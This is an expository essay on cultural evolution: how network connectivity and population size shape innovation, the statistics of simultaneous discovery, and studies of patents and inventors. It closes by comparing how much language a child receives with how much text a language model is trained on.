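The remedy game's result fits Muthukrishna and Henrich's expectation that the best level of connection is below the maximum. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that a middle level was best in a model of a population divided into groups. If the groups are too isolated, they lose techniques before anyone can combine them, and if they are too closely connected, they have nothing different to combine.

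Adding links between the same people makes know-how less likely to be lost, but it also makes everyone more alike. Adding people to the population reduces the risk of loss without this trade-off.

The best level of connection also depends on how hard the skill is to learn. Players in the remedy game could copy a recipe from a screen in seconds, so a short visit was enough. A short visit would be of little use for learning a skill as hard as the chimpanzees' ball-and-drawer task. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that hard skills may need dense networks, while easy skills with obvious results may develop faster in sparse ones.

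In simulations reported in *Pathways to cultural adaptation* (2023), sparsely connected populations had slightly more kinds of skill, but densely connected ones were more proficient. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) also used simulations and found that extra links always raised the level to which skills developed but reduced the number of different skills people invented. The average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links. These results could help with the disputes over toolkits, since a count of tool types measures variety, while a count of parts per tool is closer to measuring how far each tool has developed.

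Derex and Boyd predict from their experiment that if two prehistoric populations were the same size, the one with more markers of group identity, such as distinctive beads, would have had the more complex culture. The prediction is fairly risky because such markers signal divisions, which would slow the spread of know-how if connection were all that mattered.

### Half an hour and a thousand years

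The small size of laboratory groups is less of a problem than it seems, at least for testing Henrich's model. In that model, the benefit of more learners grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from one learner to five should help as much as going from 1,000 to 5,000. The benefit of combining what several people know can't grow in the same way, because a person can easily compare three jigsaw puzzles but couldn't study 3,000.

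Time is harder to scale down. The 72 trials of the remedy game took about half an hour, and a generation in the jigsaw experiment lasted 12 minutes. A real apprentice may have years to practise and can go back to the teacher with questions, which should make copying more accurate than in the laboratory. But researchers have to choose tasks that people can learn in minutes, and real crafts can be far harder. Caldwell and Millen admit they don't know whether giving their participants more time would have been more realistic, since even in a large population a person can watch only a limited amount.

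The tasks are also mostly within one person's reach. Fay's experiment included 31 people who each made eight planes alone, and their flights grew by 1.38 metres, about as much as in the chains with one demonstrator. Fay's team advise caution about this comparison, because the people working alone got eight attempts each while everyone in a chain got one. Nobody could get that much extra practice at a craft that takes a lifetime to learn.

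*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) uses a related comparison to isolate the drawbacks of learning from others. One person who has four 25-minute sessions keeps what they learn between sessions, whereas in a chain of four people each newcomer has to learn it again. The difference in their results therefore reflects the skill lost in passing it on and the time spent learning it. These losses recur in every generation of a chain, and in a short experiment they may outweigh anything the chain gains. Over centuries, however, a craft can keep improving only if people pass it on.

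## Simultaneous discovery and invention as recombination

In the laboratory remedy game, every group that found both key ingredients combined them. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that many real discoveries happen in much the same way once the right ideas are in circulation. One of their examples is evolution by natural selection, which the British naturalists Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace worked out separately. Both men had travelled widely among groups of islands and had read Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, a popular book about evolution. They had also read Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. If more animals are born than can survive, those with helpful differences will leave more offspring.

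Darwin and Wallace had less in common than this suggests. Darwin worked out the core of his theory soon after reading Malthus in 1838, so he can't have needed Chambers's book, which came out in 1844. Wallace reached his version in 1858, in what is now Indonesia, and posted it to Darwin, whose friends presented both men's work in London that July. Darwin argued from the way breeders choose which animals to mate, while Wallace thought domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones. Wallace also later disagreed with Darwin that natural selection could explain the human mind.

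A multiple is a discovery made independently by two or more people or teams. Multiples suggest an argument against the importance of individuals. If the necessary parts are in circulation, several people will combine them, so no single discoverer is necessary. By this argument, we would have had the theory of natural selection from Wallace even without Darwin.

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and don't depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton later extended the list to just over 260. In 1961 he made the bolder claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries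 are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists made them again after his death. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, extends the argument to technology. Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of important inventions, which found that two or more teams made almost all of them at nearly the same time.

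The argument is itself an example of multiple discovery. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, names Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had arrived at it.

### How many multiples would chance produce?

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree and scientists to blindfolded pickers. If 1,000 pickers each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, several hands will land on some apples and none on others. Simultaneous discoveries will therefore occur even if no particular discovery was bound to be made.

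The Poisson distribution describes this situation. If a discovery has an average of λ (lambda) independent discoverers, the chance that exactly *k* people make it is e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!, where e is about 2.72 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. The table shows these chances for several values of λ.

| Average number of discoverers (λ) | Nobody makes it | One person does | Two or more do | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
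|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, 37% are never made, and 42% of those that are made are multiples, meaning that two or more people make them independently. Multiples can therefore be common even when many possible discoveries are missed. For at least 99% of possible discoveries to be made, the average would have to be about 4.6, and then only about one discovery in 20 would have a single discoverer.

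Price's comparison fits Merton's list fairly well. With 1,000 apples and an average of one discoverer per apple, the Poisson distribution gives 184 discoveries with two discoverers, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton's list has 179, 51 and 17. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, reports that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he compared chance, individual genius and the "zeitgeist" (the state of knowledge at the time) as explanations. Chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist.

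But we can't infer from a good fit how many discoveries people miss, because a list of multiples leaves out discoveries that one person made or that nobody made. Those are almost three quarters of the total when the average is one discoverer per discovery. The formula also predicts too few discoveries with many discoverers. It gives about four with at least five discoverers, while Merton's list has more than a dozen. Some discoveries were probably much easier to make than others, or had more people working on them.

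The model also assumes that researchers work in isolation. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), which applies it to mathematical proofs, notes that this was more realistic before e-mail and good international telephone service. When news travels fast, the first discovery stops other people from making the second. Merton could therefore argue that most single discoveries would have been multiples if news of the first had not stopped the others. One of his arguments for this, as described by the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists worry so much about being first. Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although his biographer said that Freud found the subject boring. But worry is weak evidence, because scientists may overestimate how close their rivals are.

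Merton was more careful about inevitability than his boldest statement suggests. He pointed out that we know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed. We therefore don't know how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. This affects how governments should fund research. If enough teams work on a problem to produce two discoverers on average, halving the number of teams to avoid "wasteful duplication" would raise the chance that none succeeds from 14% to 37%.

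The same reasoning connects multiples to the collective brain account. The average number of people who make a given discovery is roughly the number who know the ideas it combines, multiplied by the chance that each will combine them. If 10,000 people know the ideas and each has one chance in 10,000 of combining them, the average is one. A larger or better-connected population has more people who know the relevant ideas, so it makes more discoveries even if nobody is cleverer.

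### The same discovery, made separately?

Two discoveries count as a multiple on the lists only if they were the same and neither discoverer relied on the other. Many famous cases meet these conditions only in part. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), historians now agree that Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, but the case of oxygen is less clear. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each produced the gas, but Priestley told Antoine Lavoisier about his experiment over dinner in Paris in 1774. Priestley also explained the gas with the old theory of combustion, which Lavoisier later overturned. So Lavoisier did not start independently, and he made a different discovery.

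Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone with the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016) points out that Bell filed a full application that he had worked on for some time, while Gray filed only a caveat, a notice that he intended to apply. When the office invited Gray to submit an application, he declined.

Whether the light bulb counts as a simultaneous invention depends on how one describes it. Many people had made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. But a critic on the patent blog IPBiz (2016) says that Edison's key patent covered a filament with high electrical resistance, which nobody else was trying at the time. A high-resistance bulb needs less current, so thinner and cheaper copper wires can supply it. A bulb that a city could afford to wire up may therefore have had only one inventor, even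 though the incandescent bulb had many. In general, the more loosely one describes an invention, the more inventors it will have. Other critics, in IPWatchdog (2011), made the related complaint that Lemley took cases from histories of science without checking that they were really inventions or really simultaneous.

A discovery may also have to be made several times before anyone notices it. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, published the idea of natural selection in 1831 in an appendix to a book on timber for warships, where it had almost no effect. Merton argues that repeated discoveries are useful partly because they give an idea more chances to be noticed. On this view, Wallace's discovery was useful even though Darwin had the idea first. Wallace's letter also pushed Darwin to publish.

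### How common multiples are today

Lists of famous cases can't show how common multiples are, because they leave out ordinary discoveries. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery* reviews studies that start from a whole field instead. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. The survey also found that 63% had been beaten at least once, which is consistent with that risk if a typical respondent had worked on about 40 projects.

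Structural biology provides a better count of simultaneous discoveries. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein usually deposit it confidentially in a shared database before they publish, so two teams that finish the same protein both leave a record even if one publishes first. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that, by this measure, 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one discoverer.

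Michaël Bikard looked for "idea twins" across the life sciences. He reasoned that two articles probably report the same finding if later papers keep citing them together in the same parentheses. His program found 10,927 such pairs. They tended to have similar wording and close publication dates, and journals had often printed them back to back to share the credit. The method misses rarely cited pairs, so it can't give a reliable overall rate of simultaneous discovery. Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more alike than others, and that he had measured this for three Nobel Prize-winning discoveries.

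The rate is far lower in patent data. Until 2013, when two applicants seemed to have invented the same thing, the US Patent Office used a special procedure to decide who had been first. It issued 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the number of patents from the corresponding years. Clancy treats this as evidence that simultaneous invention is rare. The rate is probably an underestimate, because an inventor who learns that a rival is ahead has little reason to apply. Bikard points out that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery, but the rules differ for technological invention.

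These rates are much lower than one would expect from the famous lists. In the Poisson model, a rate of 2.5% corresponds to an average of only 0.05 discoverers. But that average covers only the short time before the news gets out, and somebody might still make the discovery later. To estimate how likely this is, Clancy supposes that a project takes a year and that each year there is a 2% to 3% chance of someone else publishing the result. The chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is then 54% to 67%. The estimate assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but that chance might rise as neighbouring gaps in knowledge fill up.

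### When rivals cannot hear the news

If single discoveries are multiples cut short, as Merton claimed, two groups of scientists who can't communicate should make many of the same discoveries. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. This doesn't fit Merton's claim well, although wartime governments may also have pushed their scientists towards different problems.

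The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might be able to help. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet researchers had already done much work on such problems. George Borjas and Kirk Doran trace some of the Soviet lead to Andrey Kolmogorov and his students. Kolmogorov began publishing important work on probability in the 1930s and built a school in Moscow that attracted young talents such as Vladimir Arnold. American mathematicians did far less in the areas this school developed than one would expect from the size of their profession.

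But the reunion doesn't seem to have transformed mathematics as a whole. The total number of papers and the number of citations they received changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that both sides may have found them independently.

Good evidence suggests that important discoveries are more likely to be made by several teams independently. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would earn, using only what scientists knew before work on it began. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Proteins with several discoverers earned an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. If an important idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the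 chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is only 12%.

This helps explain how the famous lists can be so long when ordinary multiples are so rare. It also limits what the lists show. When everyone can see the prize, many people compete for it, so it doesn't much matter which of them wins. But Clancy thinks ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most fragile, because few people are looking for them and the next attempt may come decades later.

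Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after a mould drifted in through a window and killed his bacteria, and Percy Spencer got the idea for the microwave oven when radar equipment melted the chocolate bar in his pocket. Lemley observes that inventions that truly had a single inventor often come from an accident or a mistake. Muthukrishna and Henrich count both accidents and recombination as evidence against the heroic inventor, but accidents, unlike recombination, make discoveries seem less inevitable, because the more important accidents are, the less we can rely on someone else to make the same discovery.

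### Are inventions made of older parts?

The collective brain account depends on recombination being common, whether or not simultaneous discovery is. Several researchers have tested this by breaking inventions down into their components. Simonton's *Scientific Creativity* (2021) cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who examined 100 great discoveries and 100 great inventions and found that every one combined earlier ideas. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any idea has parts and it's hard to imagine what Thagard would have counted as a failure. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite family trees of portable radios and bicycles, which are better evidence because they show when each component was available and how it moved from one design to another.

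Patents allow a test on a much larger scale. The US Patent Office gives each patent codes for the technologies that make it new. Hyejin Youn and colleagues, in *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), used these codes to study American patents from 1790 to 2010. New codes became much rarer over time, but inventors kept combining existing technologies in new ways, and the ratio of new combinations to refinements of old ones stayed roughly constant. Invention therefore continued at a high rate even as new basic technologies became rarer, as one would expect if it consists mostly of recombination. However, the codes are a rough guide because they record how examiners classify an invention, not how the inventor thought of it.

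Knowing the parts of an invention is also not enough to produce it. Someone who knows 1,000 ideas could combine them in almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, most of them useless. Simonton scores the creativity of an idea by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how unlikely the idea was to occur to its creator, how useful it proves, and how little its creator knew beforehand about whether it would work. An idea that scores high on all three is rare by definition, and its creator still has to test it. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that Albert Einstein, for example, examined patents for synchronising clocks, and that clocks later appeared in his thought experiments about relativity. Other people also examined patents but did not develop the theory.

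### Contact and invention

If inventions come from combining other people's ideas, more contact should lead to more inventions. In *Invention in the City* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo and Deborah Strumsky found that patents in American cities increase faster than population. The exponent is about 1.3, so a city twice the size of another has about two and a half times as many patents. Muthukrishna and Henrich say this is exactly what one would expect if recombination drives innovation. However, Bettencourt and colleagues found that individual inventors were no more productive in large cities. Large cities had more patents per person because a larger share of their residents were inventors, and links between co-inventors did not explain the difference. City life may turn more people into inventors, but inventors may also move to cities for jobs.

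Sudden changes in contact between people make it easier to separate cause from effect. In 1840 Britain began charging one penny to send a letter anywhere in the country. Henrich told Harvard Magazine that innovation then spiked because so many more letters were in circulation. Much else was changing in Britain in the 1840s, so a rise after the reform is weak evidence on its own. But postage had previously depended on distance, so a more careful test is whether invention grew most where letters had become much cheaper.

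Alcohol prohibition in the United States, by contrast, reduced contact between people by closing the saloons where they had talked. In *Bar Talk*, Michael Andrews compared counties that lost their saloons when their state banned alcohol with counties that had already been dry. Patenting fell by 8% to 18% in the newly dry counties relative to the others. The fall was largest in the first three years and smaller among women, who seldom went to saloons. This pattern is hard to explain except by lost conversation, since sobriety should, if anything, have increased patenting. Patenting recovered as people formed new connections, but they worked with new partners and in new areas of technology.

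Max Posch, Jonathan Schulz and Henrich found that American counties with more varied surnames between 1850 and 1940 produced more patents. They used surnames to estimate the variety of people who might meet, because a county with many surnames probably has a wider range of backgrounds and skills than one populated by a few old families. Thriving counties attract newcomers, which could produce the same pattern, so the researchers relied on changes in surnames that came from national waves of immigration. But immigrants also bring labour, money and ambition, and surname data can't be used to separate the effects of these from the effect of new ideas.

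Patents may restrict recombination, since they let an owner stop others from building on an idea. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite studies of historical patent laws and of patents on human genes which suggest that protection is often too strong. They do not want to abolish it, because a study of drug patents in 92 countries suggests that an intermediate level is best.

### How much one person matters

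People still differ in how likely they are to invent something. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked the records of 1.2 million American inventors to tax data. Among the children whose school records they also had, they found that those with high maths scores were much more likely to hold patents as adults.

Scores left much unexplained, however. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, and a gap remained between rich and poor children with similar scores. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, especially if they moved young. They also tended to invent in the same technologies as the adults around them. Girls were more likely to patent in a technology if they grew up near women who did,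 but growing up near men who did had no such effect. Better schools or a general love of science would not produce such specific patterns, which suggest that children learn from particular people that they could become inventors, and perhaps how to do it.

To find out how much an outstanding scientist contributes, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues followed the collaborators of 112 leading scientists who had died early and unexpectedly (*Superstar Extinction*, 2010). The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. They had evidently lost something that other colleagues could not easily replace.

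But a star's death can set back collaborators without setting back the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay and colleagues found that after a leading life scientist died, collaborators published less in that scientist's field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. The fully connected groups in the remedy game had a similar problem, since an early success kept everyone on the same path. Studies of stars' deaths can't show what a field would have been like if the star had never lived, because most of the star's ideas were already in circulation when the star died.

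Merton allowed for differences in ability without returning to the heroic inventor. He thought that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them, each finding a part, so a genius is equivalent to a large number of less able scientists. In the Poisson model, someone who is 100 times as likely as others to join the right ideas adds as much to the average as 100 extra people. This makes little difference when thousands of people are already working on a problem, but when hardly anybody is, it could determine whether the discovery comes now or decades later.

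The claim that geniuses work alone is therefore harder to defend than the claim that they have exceptional ability. Darwin needed Malthus's writing, breeders' knowledge and a place on a survey ship, and Kolmogorov's influence depended on the students he taught. But others with the same books and voyage might not have done as well. Although thousands of people had read Malthus by 1858, only a handful thought of natural selection.

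## A child and a language model: does inherited culture count as training data?

Darwin and Wallace could combine only the ideas they had met in books, in conversation and on their travels. A language model, a program that learns by predicting the next piece of text, can draw on much of what people have ever written. A child hears far less language than a model reads, but starts with a brain that evolution shaped and learns a language that earlier generations built. People often describe children as the more efficient learners, but the comparison changes by a factor of more than 100 billion depending on whether these inheritances count as data.

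Sample efficiency is how much a learner achieves for a given amount of data or experience. A fair comparison of two learners holds either the data or the achievement constant. The usual comparison of children with language models only counts words, holding neither constant.

### Counting the words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That makes 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which it rounds up to 100 million. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank allows for a wider range, from 100,000 to a million words a month, and says that a 20-year-old who reads a lot may have met 400 million.

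Developers measure training text in tokens, and a common rule of thumb is 1.3 tokens to an English word. Motif 3, from August 2026, is one of the newest models with a published total. Its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), gives 12.5 trillion tokens. These tokens are unusually long because the model's tokenizer, the software that divides up the text, can join several words into one token. Any of the other tokenizers the developers tried would divide the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11.5 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word, or about 115,000 times what the child hears. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super trained on 25 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio to about 190,000.

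By Frank's figures, Motif 3 was trained on about 29,000 times as much language as the keen 20-year-old reader has taken in, and about 800,000 times as much as a 12-year-old from a home with little talk. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training sets into years of listening at 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a person would need about a million years to hear Motif 3's training text.

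Developers usually publish the size of a training set but little about its contents. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation for 41 releases of downloadable models. Developers adequately reported the amount of data for 37 releases, but the mix of subject areas for only three and the mix of languages for only two. They did not adequately report, for any release, how much the training text overlaps with the tests used to evaluate the model. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having learned the skill being tested.

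The two learners also achieve different things. Nemotron's training text covers 20 human languages and 43 programming languages, far more than any 12-year-old knows. But even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations. He also warns that researchers tend to give models complicated reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help, so the results are hard to compare.

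### Adding sight and the genome

Children learn from more than words. A common rough estimate is that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child who is awake for 14 hours a day would then receive about 280,000 gigabytes through one eye by the age of 12, and the other eye sees mostly the same things. Motif 3's training text is about 70,000 gigabytes, at six bytes per word. By this measure, the child receives about four times as much data as the model, even without counting touch.

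This reversal means less than it seems to, because bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 75 megabytes and learns next to nothing, while a child born blind misses almost all of the 280,000 gigabytes and still learns to talk. Some models also take in more than text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes one that accepts images and sound, so a full count for it would have to include its pictures and recordings.

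The senses probably help children more by giving words meaning than by adding data. A child can hear "dog" while looking at a dog, but a model that reads only text has to work out what dogs are like from other words. Children also influence what data they get. Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes how toddlers create chances to learn by pointing, crawling and making sounds. A toddler who points at a dog may hear the word just when they are interested in the dog.

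The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that animals learn fast mainly because they are born with highly organised brains. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider can hunt from birth. By contrast, one program for answering questions about pictures needed more than 10 million labelled examples. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question and hear the answer every three seconds, day and night, for a year.

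The genome limits how much organisation evolution can pass on. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can be one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador calculates that a list of every connection in a human brain would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times as many. The genome can therefore hold only rules for growing a brain, not a plan of the finished one, and it also has to specify the rest of the body.

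The genome's 750 megabytes is close to the 600 megabytes that the child's 100 million words would fill as text, so adding the genome to the words only cuts the model's lead from 115,000 times to about 50,000. But the size of a message is a very poor measure of the work that went into it. The best setting of the wheel in Derex's experiment can be written as four numbers, but someone testing all 20,736 settings in random order would need about 10,000 tries, on average, to find it. By Zador's account, evolution's search took quadrillions of animals and hundreds of millions of years.

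So it helps to keep three things apart:

- the data that a learner consumes
- the search that produced the data
- learning biases, which are tendencies built into the learner before it has seen any data.

Children get their learning biases from a genome shaped by evolution. A language model gets some biases from the design its engineers chose, but its connection strengths start out random. Zador concludes that training has to replace both evolution and childhood learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as "supervised learning". If he is right, some of the 11.5 trillion words make up for the evolution the model never had. It might then be fairer to compare a child with a trained model learning a new task from a few examples.

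In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognise handwritten digits, and a smaller "genome" network, with about 2,000, to generate those strengths. The generated network recognised 94% of digits before any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. A similar method classified 76% of colour photographs correctly before training, compared with 89% after full training.

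This supports Zador's view that a short set of rules can produce a capable newborn. But the networks that started well on the photographs learned no faster than the others, whereas children also seem to have a better way of learning. An inherited start sometimes helped with a related task, such as reading house numbers after learning from photographs, but a network that had inherited skill with digits was slightly slower to learn to recognise clothes.

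### Adding everyone who came before

Culture is also the result of a search, and we can put a crude upper figure on the size of that search. By a common estimate, about 117 billion people have ever been born. If each had heard 100 million words, the total would be about 10^19, a million times the number in Motif 3's training data. The table shows how the comparison changes as more is counted.

| What counts | Child | Model | Result |
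|---|---|---|---|
| Words the learner meets | 0.6 GB | 70,000 GB | Model has 115,000 times as much |
| Words and the genome | 1.35 GB | 70,000 GB | Model has about 50,000 times as much |
| Words, the genome and sight | 280,000 GB | 70,000 GB | Child has 4 times as much |
| All words ever heard, for the child only | 10^19 words | 10^13 words | Child has a million times as much |
| All words ever heard, for both | 10^19 words | 10^19 words | Practically equal |

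The figure of 10^19 words is far too high as a count of useful experience. Many of the 117 billion people died as babies, and the earliest may not have had language like ours. A remark that five people hear is counted five times, and most remarks add nothing to anyone's know-how. A child also doesn't inherit know-how from everybody. After the sea cut Tasmania off, people there gained nothing from what mainlanders later discovered. In another way the figure is too low, because it counts only words, and people also developed their know-how by handling stone, wood and plants.

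### Whose inheritance is it?

The argument for not counting culture as training data is that a learner can process only what reaches it. When we measure how long a student takes to learn calculus, we don't add the years that Newton and Leibniz spent developing it. The student still has to understand the lessons. Frank's comparison and the BabyLM challenge both count only lifetime input.

But a count of this kind treats all words as equally useful. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that language gives a child thousands of ideas that other people have already worked out. Nearly any child can learn words for exact numbers, though very few of us could invent them. People without such words struggle with exact quantities even when everyone around them can count. On this view, culture is an earlier search whose results reach the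 child in compressed form through language, teaching and tools. The wheel experiments gave a small example, since many people could adopt a correct theory that hardly anyone worked out alone.

But language models learn from the same words. Lupyan and colleagues make this point when they describe the models' intelligence as dependent, like ours, on the mental work of countless people. If the 10^19 words count for the child, they should count for the model too. The two totals then differ by about one part in a million, and the comparison no longer favours the child. The remaining difference is that the model used about 115,000 times as much text as the child to get at the inheritance.

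There seems to be no good reason to count culture only on the child's side. But counting it on both sides doesn't cancel it exactly, because the child and the model receive different parts of it. The model gets a far wider range, including technical writing in many fields, while the child gets a narrow selection, much of it from people who adjust what they say and do to suit the child. Some know-how, such as an experienced Hadza bow maker's feel for wood, may never reach the model. And some of Nemotron's training text is synthetic, so the model inherits part of its culture indirectly.

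Each way of counting suits a different purpose. A company training a model needs to know how much text to collect and process, so it should use the first row of the table. The time people took to develop English doesn't affect its budget, but the supply of text is a practical concern, since Frank warned in 2023 that developers could run out of good text. To find out which learner has the better learning algorithm, a researcher should give both the same data and compare the results. Explaining where an ability came from requires including the earlier search, whether evolution, culture or the learner carried it out.

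### Equal data, different learners

The BabyLM challenge comes closest to giving a child and a language model the same data. Since 2023 it has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the challenge has engineering and scientific aims. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised it, add that small datasets are easier to check and let teams without much money take part.

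The match with childhood is loose. Only about 40% of the original text was written for children, spoken to them or otherwise suitable for them, and the rest included Wikipedia. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains, models can now go through the text up to ten times, with no limit on computing power. A model on the larger track may therefore process a billion words by going through the same 100 million ten times.

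The organisers also let contestants train on text written by another model, without counting it towards their 100 million words, if that model had been trained only on BabyLM text. This is reasonable, because such text contains no outside information and is more like a child talking to itself. Text from a model trained on trillions of words would bring in a great deal of experience that the word count leaves out, as a parent's speech does for a child.

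BLiMP, one of the BabyLM challenge's main tests, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a small model called Pythia-160m assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability 74% of the time after training on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger model in the same series reached about 80%, so performance doesn't depend on data alone. In the first challenge, the winning entries did better on some tests than models trained on trillions of words. A child-sized amount of text is therefore enough to learn a good deal of grammar, but these results don't show that it's enough to learn everything else large models can do.

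The best methods are not very childlike. The 2025 winner on the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and changed how it chose which words to hide as training went on. Repeated reading and fill-in-the-blank exercises may make models more efficient without making them learn as children do. The 2026 tests therefore also measure how closely models resemble people. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes one score that compares the order in which a model learns words with the ages at which children learn them, and another that compares how unpredictable words are to a model with how long people spend reading them. The challenge had long been limited to English, but the organisers' announcement, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), extends it to other languages. That should help show whether a successful method is good at learning language in general or just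 suited to English.

Comparing learners on similar amounts of data can also reveal different learning biases. To turn "The dog that can bark is asleep" into a question, English speakers move the main verb, "is", to the front to get "Is the dog that can bark asleep?" A learner who moved the first suitable word would get "Can the dog that bark is asleep?" Children rarely make this kind of mistake. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children tended to follow rules based on word order, as in the second question. Children probably hear 10 to 33 million words by the age of three, so the networks had less data than a child, and they couldn't see what people were talking about. The result suggests that children bring some bias of their own to language, but doesn't show whether it comes from a special instinct for grammar or from a broader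 understanding of what sentences mean.

Another difference is that children get better at learning. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but an older child may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this with parents' reports on 1,841 children aged eight months to three years learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to *t*^κ, where *t* is the child's age and κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If every hour of listening were equally useful, κ would be 1, and a child 10% older would have 10% better odds. Frank's estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3. With a κ of 11, a child 10% older has almost three times the odds (1.1^11 ≈ 2.9).

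Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Their κ was close to 1, so training on this kind of text didn't make the models learn the way children do. He also cites evidence that putting the easiest material first doesn't help language models.

Part of the children's acceleration probably comes from brain development, since memory and speed of thought improve a lot in the first three years. Another part may come from the language they already know, because a child who understands most of a sentence can often guess the one new word in it. If so, culture supplies both the words and a method for learning more of them, much as Heyes argues for social learning. Frank's data can't separate these causes. Parents also reported which words children *said*, while the models were scored on how well they predicted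 words. A child who becomes more talkative will therefore seem to have learned faster. Frank's models were small, so his result doesn't rule out acceleration in much larger ones.

### A child without language, and a program without human games

If inherited culture accounts for much of human ability, children who receive less of it should do worse at some things. Researchers can't ethically deprive a child of language, but some deaf children grow up without access to any established sign language. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which such children had difficulty with spatial reasoning and with inferring what other people think. These children have normal human genomes, can see, and live among people who have inherited know-how. But few of their society's ideas can reach them, so the 10^19 words behind its culture are of limited use to them. Earlier search should therefore count for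 a learner only to the extent that its results reach the learner.

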